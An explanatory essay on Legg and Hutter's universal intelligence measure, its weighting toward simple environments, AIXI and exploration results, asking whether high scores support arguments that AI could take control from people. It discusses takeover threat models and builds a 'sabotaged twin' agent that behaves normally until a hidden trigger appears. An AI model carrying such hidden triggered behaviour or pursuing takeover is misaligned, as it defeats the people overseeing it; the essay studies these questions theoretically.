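# Universal intelligence and real-world capability: does skill weighted toward simple environments support AI takeover arguments?

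## What is universal intelligence, and why does it favour simple environments?

Universal intelligence is a mathematical definition of machine intelligence that Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). It puts all agents on a single scale, from a program that acts at random to a machine far more intelligent than any human. An agent's score is roughly the average reward it can earn across every environment that a computer could simulate, with simple environments counting for much more than complex ones. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report whose authors include Legg and Hutter, uses the definition as formal backing for its looser notions of human-level AI and superintelligence.

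People care about such a definition partly because they want to draw conclusions from it about AI risk. Some arguments for catastrophic risk claim first that machine intelligence will keep growing until it passes the human level, and then that a machine that far ahead could take control from people. Such an argument works only if "intelligence" means the same thing in both steps. The philosophers Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, argue that the standard version switches between two meanings. The mathematician Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replies that the whole argument can use one meaning, skill at achieving goals. Universal intelligence measures that skill as a number. If the number also tracked the power to take over, the argument could use it in both steps.

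### Agents, environments and value

According to *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011), Legg and Hutter surveyed some 70 informal definitions of intelligence and distilled them into one sentence: "intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". The remaining work is to define "agent", "goal" and "environment" precisely enough for an equation.

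The agent and the environment take turns without end. On each turn, the environment sends an observation and a reward between 0 and 1, and the agent responds with an action. An *agent*, or policy, is a rule for choosing the next action based on the whole history of observations, rewards and actions. The rule may involve chance, and it doesn't matter whether a computer program or a person pressing buttons carries it out. An *environment* is a computable process that produces observations and rewards in response to the agent's actions.

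Legg and Hutter set goals as an animal trainer does, through rewards. The agent always tries to collect reward, and the environment determines what earns it, so the scheme needs no separate goal. Building a goal into each agent would have limited it to that one goal, and having the tester explain the goal would have required more language than a dog or a simple learning program has.

Their "Two Coins Game" illustrates how an agent interacts with an environment. In each round, someone tosses two 50-cent coins, and before they settle the player guesses whether 0, 1 or 2 heads will come up. A correct guess wins both coins. The player is the agent, the guesses are its actions, the fallen coins are the observation, and the reward is $1 for a correct guess and $0 otherwise. With fair coins, one head comes up half the time and each of the other results a quarter of the time, so the best policy is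 always to guess 1. If each coin lands heads more than two-thirds of the time, guessing 2 is better. A player who keeps count of the results will learn this, unlike one who always guesses 1.

Which of two agents does better over a long run can depend on how much the distant future counts. Legg and Hutter compare an agent that quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 per round with another that explores for 80 rounds, averaging 0.2, and then earns 1.0 every round. After 100 rounds the first agent leads by 90 to 36, but the second catches up at round 640 and stays ahead from then on. Machine learning researchers usually shrink each reward by a fixed factor for every step of delay. However, a factor of 0.95 gives an agent no reason to look much more than 20 steps ahead, and whatever fixed factor is chosen, some task will require looking further ahead than it encourages.

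Legg and Hutter avoid this problem by admitting only environments whose total reward can never exceed 1. The *value* of an agent in an environment is then the total reward it can expect there, a number between 0 and 1. The Two Coins Game as described breaks this condition because a player could keep winning dollars forever, but shrinking the prizes each round fixes this. If a correct guess pays 1/2 in the first round, 1/4 in the second, 1/8 in the third and so on, the prizes add up to 1, and with fair coins the policy of always guessing 1 has a value of exactly one half. If the prizes shrank more slowly, more of the total reward would be left for players who learn late. That would be a different environment, and the definition includes both.

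### Complexity and the formula

The definition covers every computable environment that meets the condition on rewards. A computable environment can still be unpredictable, because the definition requires only that a program can calculate the odds, as it can for a fair coin. Legg and Hutter add that no known law of physics is uncomputable in this sense. If they are right, the actual world, with some goal attached, is one of the infinitely many environments in the set.

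Weighting the environments requires a measure of how complex each one is. The *Kolmogorov complexity* of an object, written K, is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it. A string of a trillion zeros has a small K because a short program can print it with a loop. A typical random string of the same length can't be produced by any program much shorter than the string itself, so its K is very large. An environment's K is the length of the shortest program that describes how it behaves.

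Program lengths depend on the computer that runs them, so Legg and Hutter fix one universal computer, the *reference machine*. Switching to another machine increases any K by at most the length of a program that translates between the two. The switch can still change which of two agents scores higher, so *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) treats every score as relative to a fixed machine.

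The *universal intelligence* of an agent π is then

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

where the sum runs over all environments μ in the set. On the left, Υ (a capital upsilon) is the score. On the right, V(π, μ) is the agent's value in the environment μ, which stands for the "ability to achieve goals" in the informal sentence. The sum over all environments stands for the "wide range". The factor 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight, and each extra bit of complexity halves it. The halving has a natural reading: it is the chance of producing the environment's shortest program by tossing a fair coin for every bit. On the reference machine no valid program is the opening stretch of another, and with programs of this kind the weights can never add up to more than 1. The score therefore lies between 0 and 1 too.

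An environment of complexity 10 has a weight of 1/1,024, and one of complexity 20 has a weight of about 1/1,000,000. An agent that raises its value by 0.001 in the first environment therefore adds about as much to its score as it would by going from total failure to complete success in the second.

Legg and Hutter use some simple agents to show what ranking this produces. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that played world-class chess, has a very high value in the chess environment. But that environment has a small weight, and Deep Blue can do nothing in any other, so its score is very low. They compare it with an agent that keeps a table of which action has brought the most reward after each observation, picks the action with the best record nine times in ten, and otherwise acts at random. This agent could not play decent chess, but it picks up elementary regularities in almost every environment,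 including many of the simplest, and Legg and Hutter rank it above Deep Blue. They regard this as the right result for a measure of *general* intelligence.

No program can compute K for every object, so nobody can calculate these scores exactly. The formula is a definition of intelligence that practical tests have to approximate.

### Why simple environments count for more

Some environments must count more than others because there are infinitely many of them, with no upper limit on their complexity. If all had the same positive weight, however small, the weights would add up to infinity, and if all had a weight of zero, every agent would score zero. For every environment to count and the total to stay finite, the weights must shrink towards zero along the list of environments.

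This arithmetic does not determine which ones. *Universal Agent Mixtures and the Geometry of Intelligence* (2023) defines a family of "weighted intelligence measures", each with its own list of weights, and treats Legg and Hutter's as the prototype. Favouring simple environments requires a separate argument, and Legg and Hutter base theirs on Occam's razor, the principle that one should prefer the simplest of the hypotheses that fit the evidence equally well.

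The argument for favouring simple environments starts from the agent's uncertainty about which environment it is in. Many different environments would have produced the same observations it has made so far. Further observations rule out some of these environments but usually leave many. To act at all, the agent has to treat some of the remaining ones as more likely than others, and it cannot work out which from the observations alone.

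An ordinary intelligence test might ask what comes after 2, 4, 6, 8. Nearly everyone answers 10, from the rule that the k-th number is 2k. But the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also gives 2, 4, 6, 8 for the first four terms, and it gives 58 for the fifth. This formula is 2k plus 2(k−1)(k−2)(k−3)(k−4), and the added part is zero for each of the first four terms. Changing the 2 in front of the brackets can make the fifth term any number, so the evidence fits every possible answer. People say 10 because they prefer the simpler rule, and the test marks 10 as correct. Legg and Hutter conclude that using Occam's razor well is part of what we already mean by intelligence.

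They also hold that using the available information well can matter more than the result. Suppose a questioner lays twenty $10 notes on a table, points to each in turn and asks "Yes or No?". If you say "Yes", he hands you the note, and if you say "No", he pockets it. You might try each answer a few times, but by the thirteenth note any sensible player is saying "Yes". Unknown to you, the questioner will shoot you if you say "Yes" to that note. A less intelligent player who hadn't noticed the pattern might say "No" and live. "Yes" was still the intelligent choice given what you could know, even though it led to a worse result.

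A measure of intelligence should therefore not depend on the result in any single environment. Legg and Hutter want agents to gain *on average* from applying the razor correctly, even if it sometimes gets them shot, and the simplicity weighting is meant to achieve this. The game with the gun is the plain game plus an exception at round thirteen. Its program must specify the exception, so it will normally be longer. If the exception adds ten bits, the plain game gets 1,024 times as much weight. A player who says "Yes" throughout loses the game with the gun but collects the reward in the plain game, which counts for far more.

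Occam's razor is widely accepted advice about what to believe. Legg and Hutter go beyond endorsing it by giving simple environments larger weights in their measure, so that agents that follow the advice score higher. Under different weights, agents that guess in another way could score higher.

An environment's simplicity is separate from how easy it is to succeed in. Legg and Hutter describe a highly complex environment, with intricate relations between actions and observations, that gives the maximum reward whatever the agent does. Even an agent that does nothing succeeds in it perfectly. A game with short rules, on the other hand, may have no short winning strategy. Legg and Hutter weight environments by complexity rather than difficulty because Occam's razor is for comparing hypotheses about how the world works, and the complexity of a good solution is a separate matter.

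### AIXI, the agent with the highest score

The agent with the highest possible universal intelligence is AIXI. Hutter defined it first, and he and Legg derived the measure from that earlier work, so its top score is no coincidence. AIXI begins with every computable environment as a hypothesis and gives simpler ones a higher starting probability, using the same weights 2^(−K). After each observation and reward, it updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule, which lowers the probability of hypotheses that predicted badly. It then considers every possible future and picks the action with the highest expected total reward. No other agent can beat AIXI's weighted total across all environments, provided that AIXI and the measure share a reference machine, a condition that *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) states. As Genewein and colleagues point out, this does not mean that AIXI earns the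 most in each environment. Nobody can build AIXI, because it relies on K, which no program can compute. Later results have also reduced the early hopes for it. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) reports that, with a badly chosen set of starting probabilities, AIXI may never settle into optimal behaviour in its actual environment.

The weighting makes the sum finite and ties it to Occam's razor, but it also gives the most weight to very simple environments. An agent can therefore gain much of its score from skill in those environments, and that skill may be a poor predictor of how it would perform in the physical and social world. Genewein and colleagues, including Legg and Hutter, acknowledge a related objection, that an average over all computable worlds may not be the relevant measure for AI systems meant to have an impact in this one.

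## How much of the score comes from simple environments?

Within two years of the measure's publication, Hibbard (2009) objected in *Distribution of Environments in Formal Measures of Intelligence* that simple environments count for too much. On any reference machine, finitely many environments determine all but an arbitrarily small part of an agent's score. Lucky early moves in a simple environment can therefore give a weaker agent a lead that a stronger agent can't make up by playing well in very difficult ones. Hibbard also suspected that longer programs should get more weight than shorter ones. Occam's razor favours short programs as answers, when an agent is looking for a program that explains its observations, but Legg and Hutter's measure uses programs as questions, and longer programs pose more difficult questions. Hibbard kept this point in the paper although the reviewers had discouraged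 it.

An exam can give more marks for harder questions, as Hibbard suggests, because it has finitely many questions. In an extended version from December 2008, Hibbard concedes that with infinitely many environments, the weights must approach zero as complexity grows. An environment with a longer program is also not necessarily harder, since even a very complex environment can give every agent the maximum reward.

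Almost all environments have a complexity above 100 bits, but Alexander (2019) says in *Intelligence via ultrafilters* that an agent's performance in environments of up to 100 bits almost completely determines its score. Alexander offers this as an example and gives no calculation.

Hernández-Orallo, Dowe and colleagues (2011), in *On more realistic environment distributions for defining, evaluating and developing intelligence*, object to the kind of environment that the measure weights most heavily. They note that a very simple program can beat the smartest human at many simple tasks, so a total dominated by such tasks could rank simple programs above people. They also argue that a randomly generated environment will hardly ever contain other agents, with a probability of "almost 0" for many reference machines. Adding realistic three-dimensional physics would not solve this, because a physical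 world can also lack other agents, and using the measure might then be like evaluating intelligence for life on Mars. They cite a comparison in which chimpanzees and human children did about equally well with space, quantities and causality, but the children were ahead in social skills, which a test without other agents would miss.

### What simple environments reward

Legg and Hutter describe two small games that show what an agent can gain in simple environments. In the first, the agent has two actions, up and down, and its observation is always blank. It earns a reward whenever its action differs from its previous one, so the best policy is to alternate. The available reward halves each round.

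The table-keeping agent that Legg and Hutter rank above Deep Blue can't learn this policy, because its table uses only the latest observation, and every observation here is the same. Legg and Hutter give it a longer memory, with a table that covers the last two actions, rewards and observations. The improved agent learns that "up" is rewarded after "down", and "down" after "up".

The other game models a playground slide. In round k, an agent at the bottom can rest for a reward of 2^(−k−4) or climb for no reward. If it climbs, it slides down in the next round whatever it does, and sliding gives 16 times the reward that resting would have given in that round. Climbing and then sliding gives more than five times the total reward of resting twice. An agent that maximises only its next reward stays at the bottom. The table-keeping agent with the longer memory is one of these, so it climbs only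 when one of its occasional random actions is a climb. Legg and Hutter's next version adds up the rewards it expects over two rounds, so it climbs.

So even tiny environments reward memory and planning, though on a small scale. They also show why Hibbard worries about luck. In the alternating game, the first round that can give a reward accounts for half of the total available, and the first three account for seven-eighths. An agent that acts at random in those three rounds, then works out the pattern and alternates perfectly, can expect 9/16 of the reward, compared with 8/16 for guessing throughout. A program that always alternates gets the full reward without learning anything.

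This example supports what Hernández-Orallo and colleagues say about single tasks, but it isn't enough to establish their conclusion about the total score. A game that rewards repeating the last action is about equally simple. The blind alternator scores zero in that game, so it averages one half over the two games, while the learner scores 9/16 in both. To outscore people overall, a simple program would have to do well across many simple games, including those where habits that succeed in other games lower the score. Other simple games also spread their rewards more evenly. If the alternating game gave a reward of 1/1,000 in each of 1,000 rounds, an agent that needed three rounds to learn it would lose at most 3/1,000 of the total reward, and the program for the game would still be short.

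These games distinguish weak agents from even weaker ones. Two capable agents that both climb the slide earn almost the same reward, so the game adds almost nothing to the gap between their scores, however much weight it has. That gap comes only from environments where the agents' expected rewards differ, so a comparison of advanced agents may depend on environments well beyond the simplest.

### One complex environment weighs almost nothing

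Any single complex environment counts for far less than a simple one. An environment of 20 bits has 2^980 times the weight of one of 1,000 bits, or about 10^295 times. An agent that goes from total failure to complete success in the 1,000-bit environment adds about 10^−301 to its score. If its performance in the 20-bit environment fell by just 10^−295 of the range from failure to success, that would roughly cancel the gain. Yet a 1,000-bit program is only 125 characters long at eight bits per character, which is a line or two of text.

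Alexander and Pedersen give an extreme example of this dominance in *Explicit Legg-Hutter intelligence calculations which suggest non-Archimedean intelligence*. They construct a reference machine on which one environment, with a one-bit program, determines the scores of a class of agents. In that environment, the agent starts with a reward of 1 and loses it if it ever takes a forbidden action. Their version of the measure allows negative rewards, and for agents whose behaviour doesn't depend on rewards, the contributions of all unrelated environments cancel out. One such agent takes the forbidden action 1% of the time and another takes it 99% of the time. Over infinitely many rounds both are certain to take it, so both score exactly 0, even though the first would be the better choice for a ten-round task. Alexander and Pedersen call their machine contrived, but they conjecture that similar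 paradoxes also arise on more familiar machines and are hard to exhibit there because nobody can work out the full sum.

### Complex environments together weigh far more

The first half of Alexander's claim is true. There are fewer than 2^101 programs of up to 100 bits, so fewer than 2^101 environments (about 2.5 × 10^30) can have a complexity of 100 bits or less. Infinitely many environments are more complex than that. *Lecture notes on descriptional complexity and randomness* (2021) gives the same count for objects in general.

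The tiny weight of each complex environment doesn't determine how much such environments count as a group, because there are so many of them. Each extra bit of complexity halves an environment's weight but nearly doubles the number of environments. If the number doubled exactly, the 1,000-bit environments would together weigh as much as the 20-bit ones, and the total over all levels would be infinite. Since the total is finite, the number must fall a little short of doubling, and that shortfall determines the combined weight of complex environments.

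The shortfall depends on K(n), the complexity of the number n itself. It is small for a round number such as 2^1000 and larger for a number with no pattern in its digits. About 2^(n−K(n)) objects have a complexity close to n. Each has a weight of about 2^(−n), so their total weight is about 2^(−K(n)).

This count relies on the rule that no program is the opening stretch of another, which Chaitin, in *A Theory of Program Size Formally Identical to Information Theory*, built into the definition of complexity. *An Algorithmic Approach to Emergence* (2022) derives the upper limit in a few steps:

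- For each n, take the fraction of all n-bit strings that are working programs. Because of this rule, the fractions add up to at most 1 over all n.
- A computer can approach each fraction from below by running all the programs and counting those that finish.
- By a standard result called the coding theorem, any list of weights with these two properties stays below a fixed multiple of 2^(−K(n)).
- Multiplying by the 2^n strings of length n leaves at most about 2^(n−K(n)) working programs, and there can't be more objects than programs.

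Incompressible strings give the matching lower limit. *New Applications of the Incompressibility Method* reports that a fixed fraction of all n-bit strings have the highest complexity possible at their length, about n + K(n), which gives the same count. The result carries over to environments because each string has its own environment, such as one that displays the string and then runs the slide game.

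The group weight 2^(−K(n)) falls only a little faster than 1/n, because K(n) is at most slightly more than the binary logarithm of n (Andreev, 2017, *Busy beavers and Kolmogorov complexity*). At 1,000 bits, a single environment weighs about 10^−301, but all the environments near that level together weigh roughly a thousandth, up to a constant factor that depends on the reference machine.

The *tail* is the total weight of all environments more complex than some cutoff. Vovk (2026), in *The universal measure of probabilistically nonrandom objects*, states that the tail above a given number of bits is within a constant factor of the sum of 2^(−K(n)) over all larger n, and that it goes to zero very slowly. For comparison, the terms 1/(n (log n)²) have a finite sum, and their tail beyond N is roughly proportional to 1/log N. Raising the cutoff from 100 to a million divides that tail by 3, and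 raising it from 100 to 10^100 divides it by 50. The environments' tail never drops below a fixed fraction of this series' tail. *Prefix and plain Kolmogorov complexity characterizations of 2-randomness* (2013) shows the same for every series with computable terms and a finite sum.

That result also weakens Hibbard's complaint about questions. If a computable rule distributes a finite total weight over the environments, the weight it gives each environment is at most a fixed multiple of that environment's simplicity weight. This holds even for a rule designed to favour long programs as far as possible. The multiple can be very large, but it doesn't grow with complexity. In this sense, no computable alternative gives extremely complex environments much more weight than Legg and Hutter do.

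Hibbard's remark about finitely many environments remains true, but it is less informative than it seems, because any infinite sum with a finite total has the same property. The important question is how far the sum must run to capture nearly all of the total. Andreev shows that the cutoff needed to leave out less than 2^(−m) of the weight grows faster than any computable function of m.

Alexander's 100-bit claim thus has no general proof, and for some reference machines it is false. Any machine can be changed to accept only programs that begin with 100 zeros, which it strips off before running the rest. Every environment then becomes 100 bits more complex and every weight shrinks by the same factor, so all agents keep their ranking. But no environment now has a complexity of 100 bits or less, so the entire score comes from environments above that threshold. On other machines the claim holds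 easily, since Hibbard proved that a suitable machine can make almost the whole score depend on any one environment. For an ordinary machine, nobody has calculated how much of the score comes from environments of 100 bits or less.

### What fills the tail

Most of a heavy tail seems to consist of random members of simple sets, rather than the richly structured worlds that would answer the objection. Vovk proves that such random members hold nearly all the weight at high complexity. Describing one takes a few bits to specify the set and many more to pick out the member, with no shortcut for the second step. For example, if the description of the set can be about three times as long as the binary logarithm of the object's complexity, a 1,000-bit object needs about 30 bits for the set and 970 for the choice of member. Among objects of 1,000 bits or more, those that don't fit this pattern have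 a combined weight of at most a constant times one in a million.

To prove this, we list all objects of complexity up to k in the order in which a computer finds them, and cut the list into blocks of 2^(k−g) objects. Naming a block takes about g bits, and giving a position inside it takes the other k − g. If an object's complexity is exactly k, those position bits can't be compressed, because a shorter description of the position would give a shorter description of the object. This argument covers every object except those left over after the last full block. There are fewer than 2^(k−g) of these, each with weight about 2^(−k), so their total weight is less than about 2^(−g).

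The allowance for describing the set has to grow with the complexity of the object. A companion note, *The universal measure of nonstochastic objects* (2026), shows that the share of the weight held by objects without a sufficiently simple set stays above zero even among highly complex objects. These objects may lack such a set without containing rich patterns, because describing a finite set that includes a very large number also specifies a number at least that large, and this alone can take many bits.

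Vovk's theorem is about finite objects, not agents, but it applies here because Legg and Hutter number the environments and define the complexity of each as the complexity of its number. How much an agent can gain in the tail then depends on what the random bits do in the environment.

Some environments reward an agent only for entering the right password. Suppose an environment gives a total reward of 1 only if the agent's first 1,000 actions, each a choice between two, match a fixed random key. Averaged over all possible keys, every agent has the same value, 2^(−1,000), because any sequence of actions matches exactly one key. Such environments can't distinguish a brilliant agent from a random one, however large their combined weight. Hibbard proves a similar result for a finite version of the measure. If all environments that have a given number of states and never return to an earlier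 state are weighted equally, every agent gets the same score, the average of the possible rewards, because past events don't help an agent predict future ones.

In other environments, the random bits don't affect the task. If a string of 1,000 random bits appears on the screen during the slide game, an agent that can ignore the string will do as well as before. *Around Kolmogorov complexity* (2015) shows that the simplicity weights of all strings add up to at most 1, so all the versions of a game with added strings together weigh no more than a constant multiple of the plain game. The agent that does better in the plain game will usually do better in these versions too.

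Random detail can also be worth learning. In a corridor with 1,000 junctions, where the correct turn at each is random but fixed, no agent can predict the turns on the first walk. If the environment keeps sending the agent through the same corridor, an agent that remembers the turns will get them all right from the second walk onwards. This advantage comes from a complex environment, but the skill it rewards is memory, and the rules of the corridor take only a few lines to write down.

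The objection therefore still holds, but in a different form from Alexander's. Environments above 100 bits, or even above a million, can hold a substantial part of the total weight, but nearly all of them combine a short description with detail that no agent can predict. If a world's regularities take 1,000 bits to state and have no shorter description, that world has a weight of about 2^(−1,000). Including every version of it with added unpredictable detail changes this weight by only a constant factor.

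The same reasoning applies to other agents. Adding one particular opponent with a 1,000-bit program to a game can reduce the game's weight by a factor of 2^1000. All possible opponents of that length together weigh far more, but a typical one is a short program with a long random list attached, and nobody can outwit a list of random moves. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues instead have in mind agents with a long history of competing with, cooperating with and modelling one another.

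Vovk's theorem can't settle whether such opponents are as rare as Hernández-Orallo and colleagues think. A universe with short laws and accidental starting conditions would also be a random member of a simple set, and life could evolve in it. They accept that some randomly generated environments would contain life, even intelligent life. Their "almost 0" is a judgement about how much weight those environments get, and they give no calculation for it.

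## Does a high score guarantee success in any one complex environment?

To take control from people, an AI system would have to succeed in one particular environment, the physical world. The smaller an environment's weight in the average score, the less a high score guarantees about performance in that environment.

### What a score implies about one environment

An agent's *shortfall* in an environment is the gap between the best value any agent could reach there and the value this agent reaches. It can't exceed 1, so even total failure in an environment of complexity K lowers the score by at most 2^(−K), or about 10^−301 when K is 1,000 bits.

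The same reasoning shows what a high score does guarantee. An agent's total shortfall is the sum of its shortfalls in all environments, each multiplied by that environment's weight. No single term can be larger than the total, so the agent's shortfall in an environment of K bits is at most the total multiplied by 2^K. If the total is 0.001, the shortfall in a 5-bit environment is at most 0.032, so the agent must do almost as well as possible there. In a 10-bit environment the limit is 1.024, which rules out nothing. This limit therefore allows the agent to fail completely in any one environment of 10 bits or more, or in several whose combined weight is at most 0.001.

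Legg and Hutter infer that an agent with a very high score performs well in most simple environments and reasonably well in many complex ones. That is a fair reading of the formula, but such an agent could still perform poorly in some complex environments, possibly including the world we live in.

### An agent that fails on cue

This arithmetic doesn't yet prove that two agents with almost equal scores can differ completely in one environment. An agent responds only to its history, and many environments can produce the same history. Changing the agent's response to a history therefore affects its value in all of those environments, so a counterexample has to keep the total loss in score small. We can build one from AIXI, the agent with the highest score. Suppose each observation is a single bit.

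1. Over the first 1,000 rounds, 2^1000 different sequences of observations are possible. Before the first round, AIXI's weighted hypotheses give each sequence a probability.
2. Only one of these sequences can occur, so the probabilities add up to at most 1. At least one sequence must then have a probability of 2^(−1000) or less. Choose such a sequence as the trigger.
3. Define a second agent that copies AIXI unless its first 1,000 observations match the trigger. If they match, it acts at random from then on.
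4. The two agents earn the same unless the trigger appears, and no environment pays more than 1 in total. The second agent's score is therefore lower than AIXI's by at most the probability of the trigger, which is about 10^−301.

An environment could display the trigger for 1,000 rounds without giving any reward, and then set a task that AIXI would master and a random agent would fail. The sabotaged agent would fail this task, although its score matches AIXI's to 300 decimal places.

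The same steps produce a sabotaged twin of any high-scoring agent that chooses its actions without randomness. The trigger can be an ordinary scene, because a few seconds of street video contain far more than 1,000 bits of unpredictable detail. The twin could match the original in a vast range of possible worlds but start acting at random when it sees a particular street on a particular afternoon.

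*Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* gives a similar construction, an agent that has memorised what AIXI would do in the first k rounds and repeats a single action forever after. The paper discounts rewards on the same schedule in every environment, so the agent's loss, both in overall score and in any single environment, is at most the share of the total discount weight that falls after round k. With a factor of 0.95 per round and a k of 1,000, this share is about 5 × 10^−23. Legg and Hutter's version has no common schedule, and an environment may give no reward until after round k. The agent can then fail completely in that environment, while the loss in its overall score still shrinks towards zero as k grows.

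Even without sabotage, every program that chooses its actions without randomness fails completely in some environment, however high its score. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*, show how to build such an environment for any given program. The environment runs a copy of the program to predict its next action, and gives full reward only for other actions. The program gets no reward, while an agent that always does something else gets the maximum. Since the environment consists of the program and a few extra instructions, it is at most slightly more complex than the program.

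### Great skill with a low score

An agent can also excel in one complex environment and have a very low score. Legg and Hutter's example is Deep Blue, whose skill at chess adds almost nothing to its score. They point out that if someone changed the rules, Garry Kasparov, the world champion it defeated, would still be a formidable player, while Deep Blue would be useless without a lot of human help. AlphaGo and AlphaFold are superhuman at Go and at predicting protein structures, but Genewein and colleagues likewise don't count them as superintelligent.

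Driving is a more practical case. AIXI starts with no knowledge of roads, and *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* warns against riding in a car that AIXI controls. Google's self-driving system would do worse than AIXI in environments unrelated to driving, but it starts with a good deal of knowledge about driving.

People may be another example. Legg and Hutter note that much of the human brain is specialised for information from the human senses. They wonder whether people have much universal intelligence compared with some machine learning algorithms, and say only experiments could tell. If people score low, a high score isn't necessary for power in the physical and social world, and a system could be dangerous without one.

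### What the convergence theorem promises

The theory of AIXI seems to offer a guarantee for some individual environments as well as a high average score. Legg and Hutter report that AIXI converges to optimal performance in any environment where a general agent can do so, citing Theorem 5.34 of Hutter's 2005 book. If the physical world were such an environment, AIXI would eventually do as well in it as an agent that had known it from the start.

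Hutter's earlier paper *Self-Optimizing and Pareto-Optimal Policies in General Environments based on Bayes-Mixtures* (2002) gives a theorem of this kind with its exact condition. Suppose that, for some class of environments, there is a single policy whose average reward approaches the best possible in every environment of the class as the agent's lifetime grows. Then an agent that works like AIXI, but considers only the environments in that class, will also approach the best possible average in each of them.

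The proof uses the limit on shortfalls described above. The AIXI-like agent maximises the weighted total, so its total weighted shortfall is no larger than the other policy's, which shrinks to zero when averaged per round. The agent's shortfall in the actual environment is at most 2^K times its total weighted shortfall. This factor may be enormous, but it stays fixed, so the agent's average shortfall per round in the actual environment also shrinks to zero.

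Hutter applies the theorem to *ergodic* Markov decision processes, which are environments with a limited number of states in which an agent can keep returning to every state. One successful policy for a life of m rounds is to act at random for about m^(2/3) rounds, estimate what each action does in each state, and then follow the best plan. In a life of a million rounds, the random phase takes 10,000 rounds, or 1%. The share is smaller in longer lives.

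However, the long run can be very long. For a finite class of such environments, Hutter proves that the average shortfall shrinks at least as fast as m^(−1/3), up to a constant factor. If that constant contains a factor of 2^1000, the theorem guarantees nothing until about round 10^903. Actual learning may be much faster than the theorem guarantees, but in some environments it is unavoidably slow. Hutter's *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* (2000) describes environments in which exactly one of N actions is rewarded. Any agent, including AIXI, may have to try almost all of them before finding it. If it takes 30 bits to specify an action, that means about a billion tries, whereas in sequence prediction the number of mistakes grows only in proportion to K.

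The theorem also does not cover AIXI, because AIXI considers every computable environment and no policy approaches the best possible result in all of them. According to *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, nobody can guarantee that AIXI succeeds even in every ergodic environment without restricting the choice of reference machine. Legg and Hutter's summary therefore overstated the theorem.

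Hutter also proved that no agent can do at least as well as AIXI in every environment and better in at least one. This doesn't distinguish AIXI from other agents, because *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* proves that the same is true of every agent, even one that does nothing. For any agent, some environment rewards exactly the moves it makes and punishes all others.

### Two doors and no way back

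No policy can succeed in every computable environment because some mistakes are irreversible. Hutter's 2000 paper gives a minimal example, "Heaven & Hell". An agent faces two doors and can never return after choosing one. In one version, the left door leads to full reward and the right door to none. In the other, the doors are swapped. The agent cannot tell beforehand which version it is in.

If an agent picks the left door with probability p, its value is p in the first version and 1 − p in the second. The two values add up to 1, whereas an agent that knew which version it was in would get 1 in each. Learning can't help, because the information arrives after the only choice that matters. If the agent could choose again every round, a wrong choice would lose it only one round's reward. The difficulty lies in acting rather than predicting. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* explains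 that a Bayesian agent's predictions converge even in worlds where actions can't be undone, provided that the true world is among its hypotheses.

The two-door game also limits what the highest possible score can guarantee. If both versions of the game have a complexity of at most c bits, then every agent, including AIXI, has a total weighted shortfall of at least 2^(−c). In an environment whose complexity K is at least c bits, multiplying this total by 2^K gives at least 1, so the total rules out no shortfall there. The game takes very few words to describe, which suggests that c is small on an ordinary reference machine.

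Hutter proposed a more lenient standard, which would count choosing the wrong door as one wrong decision, however much reward the agent loses as a result. Later definitions of *asymptotic optimality* follow this idea by comparing an agent with the best that any agent could do from the same position. Lattimore and Hutter acknowledge that an agent that walks into an inescapable "hell" then counts as optimal, since no other policy would do better there.

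AIXI fails even by this standard. Hutter had conjectured that it would succeed, at least on average over time, but Laurent Orseau proved in 2010 that it eventually stops exploring. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, illustrate this with a simpler Bayesian agent that has two actions. The first always gives a reward of 1/2. The second either gives 0 until some unknown round and 1 from then on, or gives 0 forever. The agent initially assigns a probability of 1/2 to the second action giving 0 forever.

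At the start, trying the second action once raises the agent's expected value from 0.5 to about 0.59. But suppose the agent tries it in round 100 and gets nothing. The probability that the action will ever yield a reward is then 1 in 103, and another try would bring an expected value of at most 0.46, less than the safe 0.5, so the agent never tries again. If the second action starts yielding rewards in round 200, the agent will miss half the available reward forever.

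Agents that explore more can meet the standard. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2019) defines one that approaches the optimal value in every computable environment, provided it looks only a limited distance ahead. But such thorough exploration is disastrous in a dangerous world. In 2020, the same researchers proved that an agent of this kind will, with probability 1, end up either destroyed or "incapacitated", meaning it can no longer cause its own destruction. The proof assumes that the true environment offers no way to get near-maximal reward forever.

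The reason is that the agent can never rule out a hidden reward. If it gave up on some course of action, it would ignore the possibility that one more try brings maximal reward forever. Some computable environment works that way and is consistent with everything the agent has seen, and the agent has to do well in that environment too. It therefore keeps trying everything, including actions that can destroy it.

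Many actions in the real world cannot be undone. A robot that drives off a cliff may learn nothing from the fall, and a player shot by the questioner in Legg and Hutter's banknote game cannot play a fourteenth round. One of the three researchers recalls wondering as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough, but he thought it unlikely and never tested it. For an AI system, a failed attempt to take control could also be irreversible if people noticed it and shut the system down for good.

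Outside help can make exploration safer. Cohen and colleagues also define an agent that explores only by letting a mentor choose its actions. In the long run, it does at least as well as the mentor and almost never needs to ask. This guarantee depends on a mentor who can be trusted to avoid disaster in that particular environment, and the agent's score doesn't measure the mentor's reliability.

### Entailment and correlation

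A defender of the measure can reply that nobody would build the sabotaged agent, because a designer who wants good performance has no reason to add a 1,000-bit trigger to an ordinary agent. In the agents that people do build, a general method usually helps with many tasks. In Legg and Hutter's series of simple agents, for example, a longer memory or more planning ahead improves results in a wide range of environments. Human abilities are correlated too. Legg and Hutter cite a broad consensus that standard intelligence tests all measure roughly the same thing, and that the scores predict academic performance and success in other mentally demanding work, even though the test puzzles differ from the tasks people face there.

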